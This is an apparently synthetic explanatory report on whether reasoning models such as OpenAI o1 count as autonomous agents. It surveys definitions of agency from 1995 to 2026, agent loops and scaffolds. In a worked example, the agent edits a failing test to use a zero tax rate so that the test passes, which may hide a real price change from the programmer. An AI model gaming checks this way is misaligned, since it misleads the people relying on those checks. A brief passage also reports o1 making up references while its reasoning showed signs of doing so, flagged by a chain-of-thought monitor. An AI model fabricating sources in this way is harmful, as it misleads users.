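# Whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are autonomous agents

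## What the question asks: long thinking and autonomous action

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The American company OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write out lengthy working before it answers. An autonomous agent, loosely, is a system that acts on its surroundings, takes in the result and continues for an extended period without a person directing each step. o1 divides a problem into parts, generates sub-questions and reviews its own working without further prompting, and some commentators have interpreted this as a form of agency. Others see o1 as a better component for agents that are run by other software.

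OpenAI's launch material could be read either way. *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) suggested that developers could use the model "to build and execute multi-step workflows". It also said that the preview could not browse the web and that its programming interface (API) lacked function calling, the feature through which developers connect a model to outside tools. When OpenAI launched the full version (VentureBeat, *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate*, 2024), browsing and function calling were still in preparation, according to Neowin's *OpenAI o1 is now out of preview, adds support for image uploads*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the date o1 leaves the API, but the question still applies to newer models, which combine the same kind of thinking with tools.

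### Models, thoughts and loops

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software translates the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software translates these back into text, a process engineers call inference. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens that one inference call can hold, including both input and output. The model can use only the text in that window and what training has left in its parameters.

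A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes, and then reads back as context, on the way to its answer. Writing helps because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can use a partial result it has written in the next step. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through its training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one fails. In self-prompting, a model writes its own next sub-question or instruction, which then steers what it writes next. In self-reflection, a model checks, doubts or revises its own earlier steps. In some fields, o1 did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt at each, against 12% for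 GPT-4o. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected that "reasoning" has no robust definition for language models, though he thought the word adequate for the problem that OpenAI was trying to solve. "Thinking" has the same weakness, and in this field it usually means only producing a chain of thought.

This text has no effect outside the model unless other software reads it and acts on it. A tool call is text that a model writes and other software executes, such as a search, a command or a file edit. An observation is what the environment returns for the model to read after a tool call. In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, software executes it, and the model reads the observation and chooses again. The scaffold, which some sources call the harness, is the software around the model that runs this loop, supplies the tools and manages memory.

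### One failing test, handled in two ways

Suppose a programmer maintains the code for a small online shop. One of her software tests (a short program that checks whether another program gives the expected result) adds up an order of three items, which should total 29.97. The test fails, and she asks why.

She might paste the function and the test into a chat window. This is a single call, in which the model receives one prompt and returns one answer, with no outside information in between, however long it thinks. A reasoning model may write for some minutes. It considers rounding errors, works through the sum and finds nothing wrong. It then checks what else the function depends on and finds a line that multiplies the total by a tax rate from a settings file. It repeats the sum with a rate of zero and gets 29.97. It tells the programmer that the settings file probably contains a tax rate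 above zero.

That is a good answer and may well be correct, but she did not paste the settings file, so the model inferred its contents without reading it. The model received new information only once, in the prompt, and generated everything after that itself. More thinking could help it rule out explanations that conflict with the code in the prompt, but would not let it open the settings file.

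At launch, the length of such a call was also limited. According to figures Willison collected from OpenAI's documentation, a request took from a few seconds to several minutes, OpenAI suggested a budget of around 25,000 tokens for the hidden reasoning, and o1-preview could produce at most 32,768 tokens of output in all. The *OpenAI o1 System Card*, the company's safety report on the model, shows what can happen when a question needs an outside fact. OpenAI (2024) ran an automated monitor over about 102,000 chains of thought from synthetic prompts and flagged 43 in which the model made something up while its reasoning showed signs that it was doing so. These cases arose mainly when the prompt asked for references to articles, books or websites, which the model could not easily check without internet search. They were rare, but as in the example, the model could not look up the missing fact.

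Now suppose that the programmer gives the same request to an agent loop with access to her files.

| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold does | New information for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the test | Runs it | The total came to 32.37 |
| 2 | A request to open the settings file | Reads the file | The tax rate is 8% |
| 3 | An edit that makes the test use a rate of zero | Changes the file | The edit succeeded |
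| 4 | A request to run the test again | Runs it | The test passes |
| 5 | A message to the programmer | Shows it and ends the turn | None |

The model receives new information four times after the initial request, and each time that information could have been different. If the settings file had shown a rate of zero, step 3 would have made no sense and the model would have had to look elsewhere. The loop also changed a file on the programmer's disk, though it is less clear whether the change improved it. If the shop began charging tax last week, the expected total was out of date, and the edit has hidden a fact that she needed to know.

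Bolin describes the same pattern in Codex. After each tool call, the scaffold appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the full prompt, so the prompt grows each round. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the model continues from that list. The scaffold therefore provides part of the model's memory across a long task.

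### Three meanings of "it works for a long time"

People say of both arrangements that the system "works for a long time", and the phrase can mean at least three things.

Long thinking means generating many tokens of thought before giving one answer. ChatGPT Pro, the subscription that OpenAI launched together with the full o1, included a mode that spent more computing power on each question. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, these answers took long enough that ChatGPT displayed a progress bar and sent a notification to users who had switched to another conversation. The user still got one answer at the end. In the failing-test example, this is the single call with more tokens to think, so the model considers more hypotheses and does more checking but still doesn't look at the settings file.

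Repeated action means making many tool calls and observing the result of each. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of these calls in a single turn. Repeated action requires neither long thinking nor independence. For example, a model can work through a list of possible causes by trying each one, writing a single line before each command and waiting for the programmer to approve it.

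Unattended running means operating for many hours without human intervention. Suppose the shop's full set of tests takes six hours. A loop that starts the tests in the evening, waits, and reports the result in the morning has run all night on one tool call and perhaps two sentences of thought. A scheduling program from the 1980s could do nearly as much. Elapsed time is therefore weak evidence of autonomy, which is how far, and for how long, a system chooses and carries out its steps without human intervention. The time a skilled person would need for the same task is a separate measure, and it is often unclear which measure is meant in headlines about agents that "work for hours".

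Software around a model can raise its score without forming an agent loop in the sense of the table above. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI took a model that it had trained further from o1 and gave it the contestants' ten hours for six problems. Software sampled many candidate programs for each problem and picked 50 to submit, using test results and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, while random picks from the same candidates would have averaged 156. In OpenAI's account, the test results were used to choose among finished programs and did not go back to the model as observations for it to act on. The system can still look like long autonomous work, because it generated a lot of text, used a lot of machine time and ran programs.

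### The two claims

One claim, which this report calls the agent claim, is that o1-style models are themselves agents. A speculative version appears in *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post offers the formula "Agency = Prediction + Decision" and compares o1 with AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines perfect prediction with perfect decision-making. On this view, o1's underlying language model supplies the prediction, and its trained chain of thought supplies the decisions by searching implicitly among possible lines of reasoning. The model in the example dropped rounding and turned to the tax rate without being told to. If making that kind of choice is enough to be an agent, the model is already one before anyone connects it to a tool.

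*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes a more modest position. Developers had already built "agentic workflows", software that prompts a model repeatedly so that it reflects on its output and improves it. Training a model to take those steps directly moves part of that software's job into the model, but not necessarily all of it. The formula from the primer also has no term for an environment. Whether o1 is an agent also depends on whether a decision about what to think next counts as an action, and the answer varies with the definition of an agent.

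The opposing claim, the component claim, is that o1-style models only improve the step inside a loop that something else runs. In ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an explainer for software engineers, the model reasons at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done. The way Codex sends its requests is consistent with this division. The model does not run between requests, and each request is stateless, in Bolin's description, meaning that the server does not rely on a stored conversation and Codex sends the history again every time.

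The two descriptions of Codex differ, though, on what decides when to stop. ByteByteGo attributes that decision to the harness. Bolin, who works on Codex, writes that the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. The scaffold enforces the stop, but the model's output triggers it and also determines which tool to call and with what arguments. Along with each tool result, Codex returns the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, so that a line of thought can continue across many actions. A defender of the agent claim can reasonably ask what is left for the scaffold to decide. One thing it still decides is what the model is permitted to do, which matters a good deal for how long the system can run unattended.

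Results are also hard to credit to the model or the scaffold alone. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares scaffolds around Codex, including one that has the agent stop and report when it meets a difficulty. That scaffold used more tokens, weighted by cost, than the plain one in every comparison on two sets of interactive tasks. On one set, ARC-AGI-3, the scaffolds that scored higher on average also cost more. The paper suggests that writing the report prompts extra reasoning where the agent is unsure, even though the model and its reasoning setting stay the same. It does not claim to have shown this, and the causation may run the other way, since an agent that reaches later levels has more to do and so uses more tokens. If the suggestion is right, a scaffold can change how much a model thinks as well as what it can do.

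The two claims may hold for some models and not others. One could be true of o1 in September 2024 but false of a model that calls tools in the middle of its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the spread of reasoning systems and the companies' work on agents as happening "in parallel", which leaves open how far one has led to the other.

### What depends on the answer

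If the agent claim is correct, evaluators should be able to learn much of what matters about a model's agency by asking it questions in a chat window. If the component claim is correct, those questions could miss most of it, and evaluators have to test the model with real tools inside scaffolds, including scaffolds its developer never built. Thinking time complicates both kinds of test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the performance of reasoning systems depends partly on computing power at the time of use, so their effective capabilities can change after development. A result at one setting may therefore not predict how the model performs with more computing power.

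Whom a rule on "AI agents" binds depends on what counts as the agent. If it is the model, the rule binds the model's developer and applies wherever the model is used, even by a customer who only wants help with algebra. If it is the whole system, the duty may fall on whoever connected the model to a command line, and the developer may never learn of it. Responsibility can also be split among the providers of a system's tools. The sandbox in Codex restricts the files and networks that a command can reach, but it covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Bolin points out that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

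If a single call gives the programmer with the failing test a wrong diagnosis, she loses some reading time, because nothing happens until she acts on it. Before she uses the loop, she has to decide which files it may change, which commands need her approval, and whether a passing test is what she wants.

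## Definitions of an agent, 1995 to 2026

Computer scientists disagreed about what an agent is long before language models could call tools. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, reported Carl Hewitt's remark that the question embarrasses people who build agents, much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, used so loosely that it confuses the research. More than thirty years later, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition. As a result, researchers evaluate systems with very different abilities under the same name. For example, a benchmark called Massive Multitask Agent Understanding measures how well a system reasons, plans and corrects itself, but does not place it in an interactive environment, so the test is incomplete for anyone who thinks an agent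 has to act on something.

Most definitions imply a test for whether a system is an agent, though the test is often looser or stricter than the wording suggests. A thermostat, which several of these writers discuss as a borderline case, passes some of these tests and fails others.

### Perceiving and acting

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, gives the broadest of the well-known definitions. It defines an agent as anything that can be regarded as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A sensor is whatever brings information in, and an effector is whatever the system uses to change something outside itself.

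Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that Russell and Norvig's definition rules out almost nothing. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program senses and acts. A pocket calculator, for example, would be an agent whose environment is the person pressing the keys. Russell and Norvig might not have objected to this, since they intended the notion as a tool for analysing systems and did not claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

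*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a later edition of the textbook, in which Russell and Norvig give an unusual description of autonomy. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own observations and learning. A sprinkler that waters a lawn at six every morning for ten years without human attention has hardly any autonomy in this sense, because its designer fixed its behavior in advance.

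Wooldridge and Jennings set more conditions. They described a "weak" notion of agency, which they thought relatively uncontentious, with four properties:

- Autonomy: the system works without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over what it does and over its internal state.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes there.
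- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, so it does more than respond.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, possibly including people.

The pro-activeness condition rules out a calculator, which does nothing until someone presses a key. Wooldridge and Jennings list a user at a graphical interface among the possible environments, which makes the reactivity condition easier to meet. On that reading, a conversation can be an environment, and the user's next message is a change in it.

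They also quote a 1994 definition by Etzioni and colleagues of a "softbot", or software robot, which issues commands to a software environment and interprets the feedback. Its effectors include the command that moves a file, and its sensors include the command that lists the files in a folder. With a language model in place of its planning program, a softbot would be roughly a present-day agent loop.

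Some AI researchers of the time used "agent" in a stronger sense, for systems described or built in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Wooldridge and Jennings drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs such terms. They borrowed an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. This description is coherent but gains us nothing, because a simpler mechanical explanation is available. The problem with this test is that the answer depends partly on the observer. A program could stop being an agent when an engineer works out how it operates, even though the program has not changed.

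### Why a payroll program is not an agent

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it later senses. In their account, the system does not need anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. Its agenda may consist of goals that a designer gave it. A software agent, once started, typically runs until it decides to stop.

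Their counterexample is a payroll program, which arguably senses the world through its input (hours worked, rates of pay) and acts on it through its output (the payslips). It is not an agent because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also does not persist, since it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again.

A program can persist over time without its actions affecting what it later senses, and the reverse is also possible. While discussing someone else's definition, Franklin and Graesser ask about a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day each month. Such a program could run for years without anyone touching it, so on a generous reading it persists, but this month's payslips do not change next month's timesheets. A program that opens a valve, reads the water level once and exits does affect what it senses, but it does not persist.

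Programs that do the same job may differ in whether they are agents. A spell checker that runs when the writer asks for it is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that monitors the writer's typing and corrects mistakes as they appear might well be. A machine can also be an agent in one environment but not another. In Franklin and Graesser's view, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room, because it cannot sense anything there.

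A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heater, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result and remarked that strange things happen at the extremes of a definition. They expected to define more useful classes of agent by adding conditions such as learning or planning.

Lassiter and Bent describe two research tasks that show what feedback adds. In visual question answering, a system receives one fixed view and answers a question about it. In embodied question answering, someone asks which room the blue couch is in, and the system has to move through the house until it finds the couch. Each move changes what its camera shows next. Researchers call both systems "agents", but only the one that moves through the house has feedback in Franklin and Graesser's sense.

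### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would lie there even if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

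Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it reaches the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose that someone moves the cheese, so that *q* falls to 0.1, or makes the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. Either change swaps the two figures, and a mouse that knows about it should go left. If the mouse does switch, then its rule for choosing depends on what its choices lead to, and this dependence is what makes it an agent. Kenton and colleagues represent the dependence as an arrow in a causal diagram, and give an algorithm for finding such arrows from experiments.

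The mouse must have a chance to learn of the change, for instance over repeated trials. If an experimenter alters the ice in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a habit, the mouse cannot adapt, and the experimenter cannot tell from the result whether it is an agent.

A thermostat is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but not on its own under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to adapt when its actions have different effects. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, and its rule does not change. If the designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent.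 Feedback and adaptation are different requirements, since the thermostat responds to the results of its own actions without changing its rule.

They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The learned policy in general is not, because it is frozen after training. Some frozen systems are harder to classify, however. A thermostat with an extra rule that reverses the signal if the room cools after the heater comes on would cope with the rewired heater without its designers' help. One could call this adapting its policy, or following a longer fixed policy that already covered the case. The definition can be applied clearly only after someone has chosen between those descriptions, and the same choice arises for any system that has frozen parameters but reads a record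 of what its earlier actions did.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of "functional agency" based on the one in *Discovering Agents*. It also observes that AI researchers usually set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Several accounts from 2023 onwards describe what makes a system more or less agentic instead of dividing agents from other systems. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that they think increase agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if it had been designed or trained for a particular measurable objective.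 Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions far into the future.

A person can compile a literature review with a search engine or with a more agentic system. With a search engine, the person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and then searches the literature itself, as WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, did to some extent. The main difference is that the task is more underspecified, because the user no longer says which papers matter. The review may still have no effect until somebody reads it.

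Directness of impact also affects how a system can cause harm. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses the same four properties, notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a chatbot wrote. An agentic system, by contrast, can attack a website itself.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, describes agentic systems as ones that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". Complexity and supervision both come in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions and reproduces a longer version of this one, in which the system's actions consistently contribute to goals "over an extended period of time" and nobody has specified its behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and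 Gabriel note that the definitions disagree about time. Some, including OpenAI's, emphasise planning over a long period, while others accept any objective that a designer has set, however quickly the system can achieve it.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, declined to add another definition and collected the factors that already led people to call a system more agentic. They point out that the thermostat qualifies under the traditional definition but that people who work with language models use the word more narrowly. The factors fall into three groups:

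- Environment and goals: a system is more agentic if its environment is complex, for example because tasks take a long time or circumstances change unexpectedly, and if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
- Interface and supervision: it is more agentic if people can instruct it in ordinary language and it then acts for them with little supervision.
- Design: it is more agentic if it uses tools or planning, and if a language model directs its control flow, the order in which the parts of a program run.

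Planning here includes reflection and breaking a goal into subgoals. A system can do both without acting on anything outside itself, so planning is one of the few ways, in these accounts, that purely internal work can make a system more agentic. Such work does not necessarily make the system better. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues compared agents built around debugging, search and reflection with a simple program that called the same kind of model again, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever the model's code failed the example tests. The best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than the simple program, and one of them cost over 50 times as much.

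*The AI agent spectrum*, a December 2024 Interconnects post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, arranged systems from simplest to most complex. The simplest is one language model with one tool, such as a chat application with search. It is followed by a model with several tools, several models working together, and loops over model calls. The next systems have general access to a screen, keyboard or command line, and the most complex are future agents that no single computer contains. Lambert admits that the scale compresses several factors into one line, including the number of actions available and the restrictions on the agent.

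Lambert's post also describes how people used the term at the time, when an AI agent meant anything that interacts with the digital or physical world "during its output token stream". Even a model that runs one search in the middle of an answer fits this definition, while loops appear only at the fourth step of his scale. He expected that people would soon stop calling basic tool use an agent.

The survey by Lassiter and Bent grades systems on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence means the system stays logically consistent in its memory, context and intent. This is stricter in one respect than Franklin and Graesser's persistence, because a system that runs continuously but loses its memory of what it was doing earlier is persistent without being coherent.

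### Autonomy separate from the rest

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, although the words "agent" and "autonomous" often appear together. They quote a definition of autonomy from robotics, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time", and observe that many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense. These robots work for long periods but affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues do not attribute agency to them.

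*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback as it works has more agency and less autonomy.

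Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they use the example of a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the user's role while keeping the model, tools and environment constant.

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when asked.
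2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, shares out the tasks and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and expert advice while the agent plans and carries out the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
5. As an observer, the user can watch but takes no part.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the scale for practical risk assessment and requires stricter controls at higher levels. It traces such scales back to one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines. If Feng and colleagues are right, the level of autonomy depends largely on a product's design and rather little on the model inside it. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so a system could run for days with no human present and still have low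 autonomy if a second agent approved each step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. It depends on how much the system can change and on whether the environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning the system reaches the outside world only through people. Goal complexity rises as a system handles goals with more parts and harder trade-offs. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. They score four systems as examples.

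| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a chatbot on its own | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score the chatbot higher on efficacy than AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo makes moves and sees the opponent's replies. They reason that a Go board is a closed simulation, whereas a chatbot influences people, who then act in the real world. They also write that something unable to influence any environment is not an agent. Whether a system that only writes answers is an agent therefore depends heavily on whether influence through a reader counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give this kind of influence some credit, while Chan and colleagues consider a system less agentic when its impact passes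 through a human, because that impact is less direct.

### What developers call an agent

Companies that build agents tend to use shorter definitions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. This definition depends on who chooses the next step. Lassiter and Bent quote Anthropic's wording to show how much leading companies differ in their definitions.

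Anthropic's definition excludes what developers usually call a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. Suppose the programmer from the online shop writes a script that runs her tests every night, pastes any error message into a prompt and emails her the model's explanation. The script uses a model and tools in a real environment, but it is not an agent under this definition because the model never chooses what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, refer to AI agents that "merely execute predefined workflows", and argue only that these may need less oversight than agents that act independently.

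OpenAI's definitions are looser. Lassiter and Bent quote one that describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Willison (2025) reported another from the press pack for the company's DevDay that October, which describes an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Neither mentions a tool, a loop or an environment, and it is unclear from either whether a system that translates a text on request has worked independently.

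In the 1990s, Franklin and Graesser discussed an IBM definition almost the same as OpenAI's. It described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy", and they asked whether this could stretch to include a payroll program. They also separated two ordinary meanings of "agent": someone who acts, and someone who acts in another's place with permission. OpenAI's wording fits the second meaning, which is reasonable for telling customers what a product is for. But acting for someone requires acting, and OpenAI's definition leaves open what counts as an act.

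Willison complained that OpenAI was making the meaning of "agent" less clear. He had settled on his own definition, "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLMs are large language models. This is close to a plain description of an agent loop and is easy to check. It doesn't require a model to run for long or act independently, so it covers a model that runs two searches and then answers, as well as one that waits for a person to approve every command.

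Loose definitions also affect users. Lassiter and Bent cite Shome and colleagues (2026), who found that people were unsure what agents could do and when to take over from them. Some hesitated to write a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent might do in response.

### Defining a model and defining a system

Nearly all these definitions apply to a system, of which a model may be only one part. Feng and colleagues explicitly define an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and operates and acts in an environment. Kapoor and colleagues use "compound AI systems" and "AI agents" as synonyms. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe agents as systems. In Willison's definition, models call the tools, but the tools and the loop are also part of the definition, so a model with neither is not an agent. Lambert comes closest to defining an agent as a model,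 because he starts with any language model that uses tools, but even then other software has to carry out the search.

We therefore can't say whether a model is an agent without knowing what surrounds it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel specify ChatGPT-3.5 on its own and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools in their examples, and they warn that the same model can have a very different profile in another scaffold.

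This does not settle the dispute in favour of the component claim. A model behind a chat window is also a system and can be tested like any other. Part of an agent may also be an agent itself. Franklin and Graesser held that subroutines of agents need not be agents, but they gave examples of some that are. In the robot Herbert, each layer sensed the world and acted on it for its own task, and they counted every layer as an agent. They doubted that other designs, in which only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, could be divided into smaller agents.

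An agent loop looks more like the design that is hard to divide, since the model can neither sense nor act without the scaffold. Someone who considers the model an agent could reply that a person's brain also has no direct contact with the world, and that the scaffold is closer to eyes and hands than to another decision-maker. That reply is weaker the more the scaffold decides.

Kenton and colleagues extend the boundary back in time to include the process that created the system. Different answers can therefore be correct, depending on whether one asks about a model alone, a model with its scaffold, or a model with its training.

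### The tests

Apart from the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, the definitions use various combinations of six tests. Persistence and duration without a human are easy to confuse. A system persists if it keeps acting over time, even if a person approves each action, whereas duration is how long it continues with nobody involved. No definition here sets a minimum in hours or days. Shavit and colleagues come closest with "extended period", as does the robotics definition with "protracted period", so any threshold has to come from whoever applies the test.

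| Test | A system passes if | Definitions that require it | Accounts that treat it as a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside environment | It takes in information from something outside itself and can affect it | Russell and Norvig; Franklin and Graesser; Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (efficacy); Chan and colleagues (directness of impact) |
| Feedback | Its actions change what it takes in later | Franklin and Graesser; Willison, through the loop | None as a separate dimension |
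| Persistence | It keeps acting over time and does not stop after one output | Franklin and Graesser; Shavit and colleagues | Lassiter and Bent (temporal coherence) |
| Own choice of steps | It chooses what to do next, and nobody fixed the order in advance | Anthropic; Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues (underspecification); Kapoor and colleagues (control flow) |
| Goal | It works towards some result, even if someone else chose the result | Wooldridge and Jennings; Franklin and Graesser; Willison | Chan and colleagues; Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (goal complexity) |
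| Duration without a human | It continues while nobody directs or approves its steps | Wooldridge and Jennings and OpenAI require independence but give no length of time | Kapoor and colleagues (supervision); Feng and colleagues (the user's role) |
| Adaptation | It would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this | Kenton and colleagues | Lassiter and Bent (learning and adaptation) |

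## From external self-prompting to o1, 2022 to January 2025

Under Anthropic's definition, whether a system is an agent depends on who chooses the next step. In 2023, a developer who wanted a language model to split up a problem, check its work and try again usually wrote a program that prompted it for each step in turn. By the end of 2024, o1 did all three within a single answer because OpenAI had trained it to. The failures of the earlier programs show what the models of the time could not do reliably.

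### Prompts and outer programs, 2022 and 2023

The earliest form of self-prompting needed no program. Willison traces it to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, a May 2022 paper that introduced the trick of telling a model to think step by step. He regards o1 as a specialised extension of this trick.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, objected that such reasoning has no contact with the outside world, so a model can invent a fact early on and build the rest of its answer on it. They instead had the model alternate thoughts with actions in an agent loop. For general-knowledge questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and finish with an answer. In the main experiments, they prompted PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, with a few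 worked examples and did no further training.

An agent normally chooses from a set of actions *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything the model could write in language. A thought is a choice from *L*. It doesn't affect the environment, so no observation comes back, and the thought only lengthens the context.

With tools, the model's failures shifted from invented facts to mainly reasoning errors and unhelpful searches. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time, slightly less than the 29.4% for a chain of thought without tools. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct was ahead by 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's.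 But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, against 16% without tools, and in one frequent pattern the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

The ReAct researchers also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on only 3,000 successful attempts, which taught the models the pattern better than examples in a prompt did. At those sizes, ReAct had been the worst of four methods with prompting alone, but it was the best after fine-tuning.

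Later work cast doubt on how much the prompted version had reasoned. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on sequential tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. It attributed ReAct's performance mainly to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupted the results.

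*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) puts a second loop around the first. An "actor" model attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, another model call generates a short lesson from the record, for example that a certain early action was a mistake. The outer program stores the lesson, resets the environment and includes the lesson in the next prompt. The model's parameters never change, so all the learning is in the stored text. Because context windows were small, the program usually kept only one to three lessons.

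On ALFWorld, the outer program told the model to reflect if the model repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions in one attempt. With this crude rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while ReAct alone stopped improving after six or seven. On HotpotQA, agents that retried without the reflection step solved none of the questions they had failed on the first attempt.

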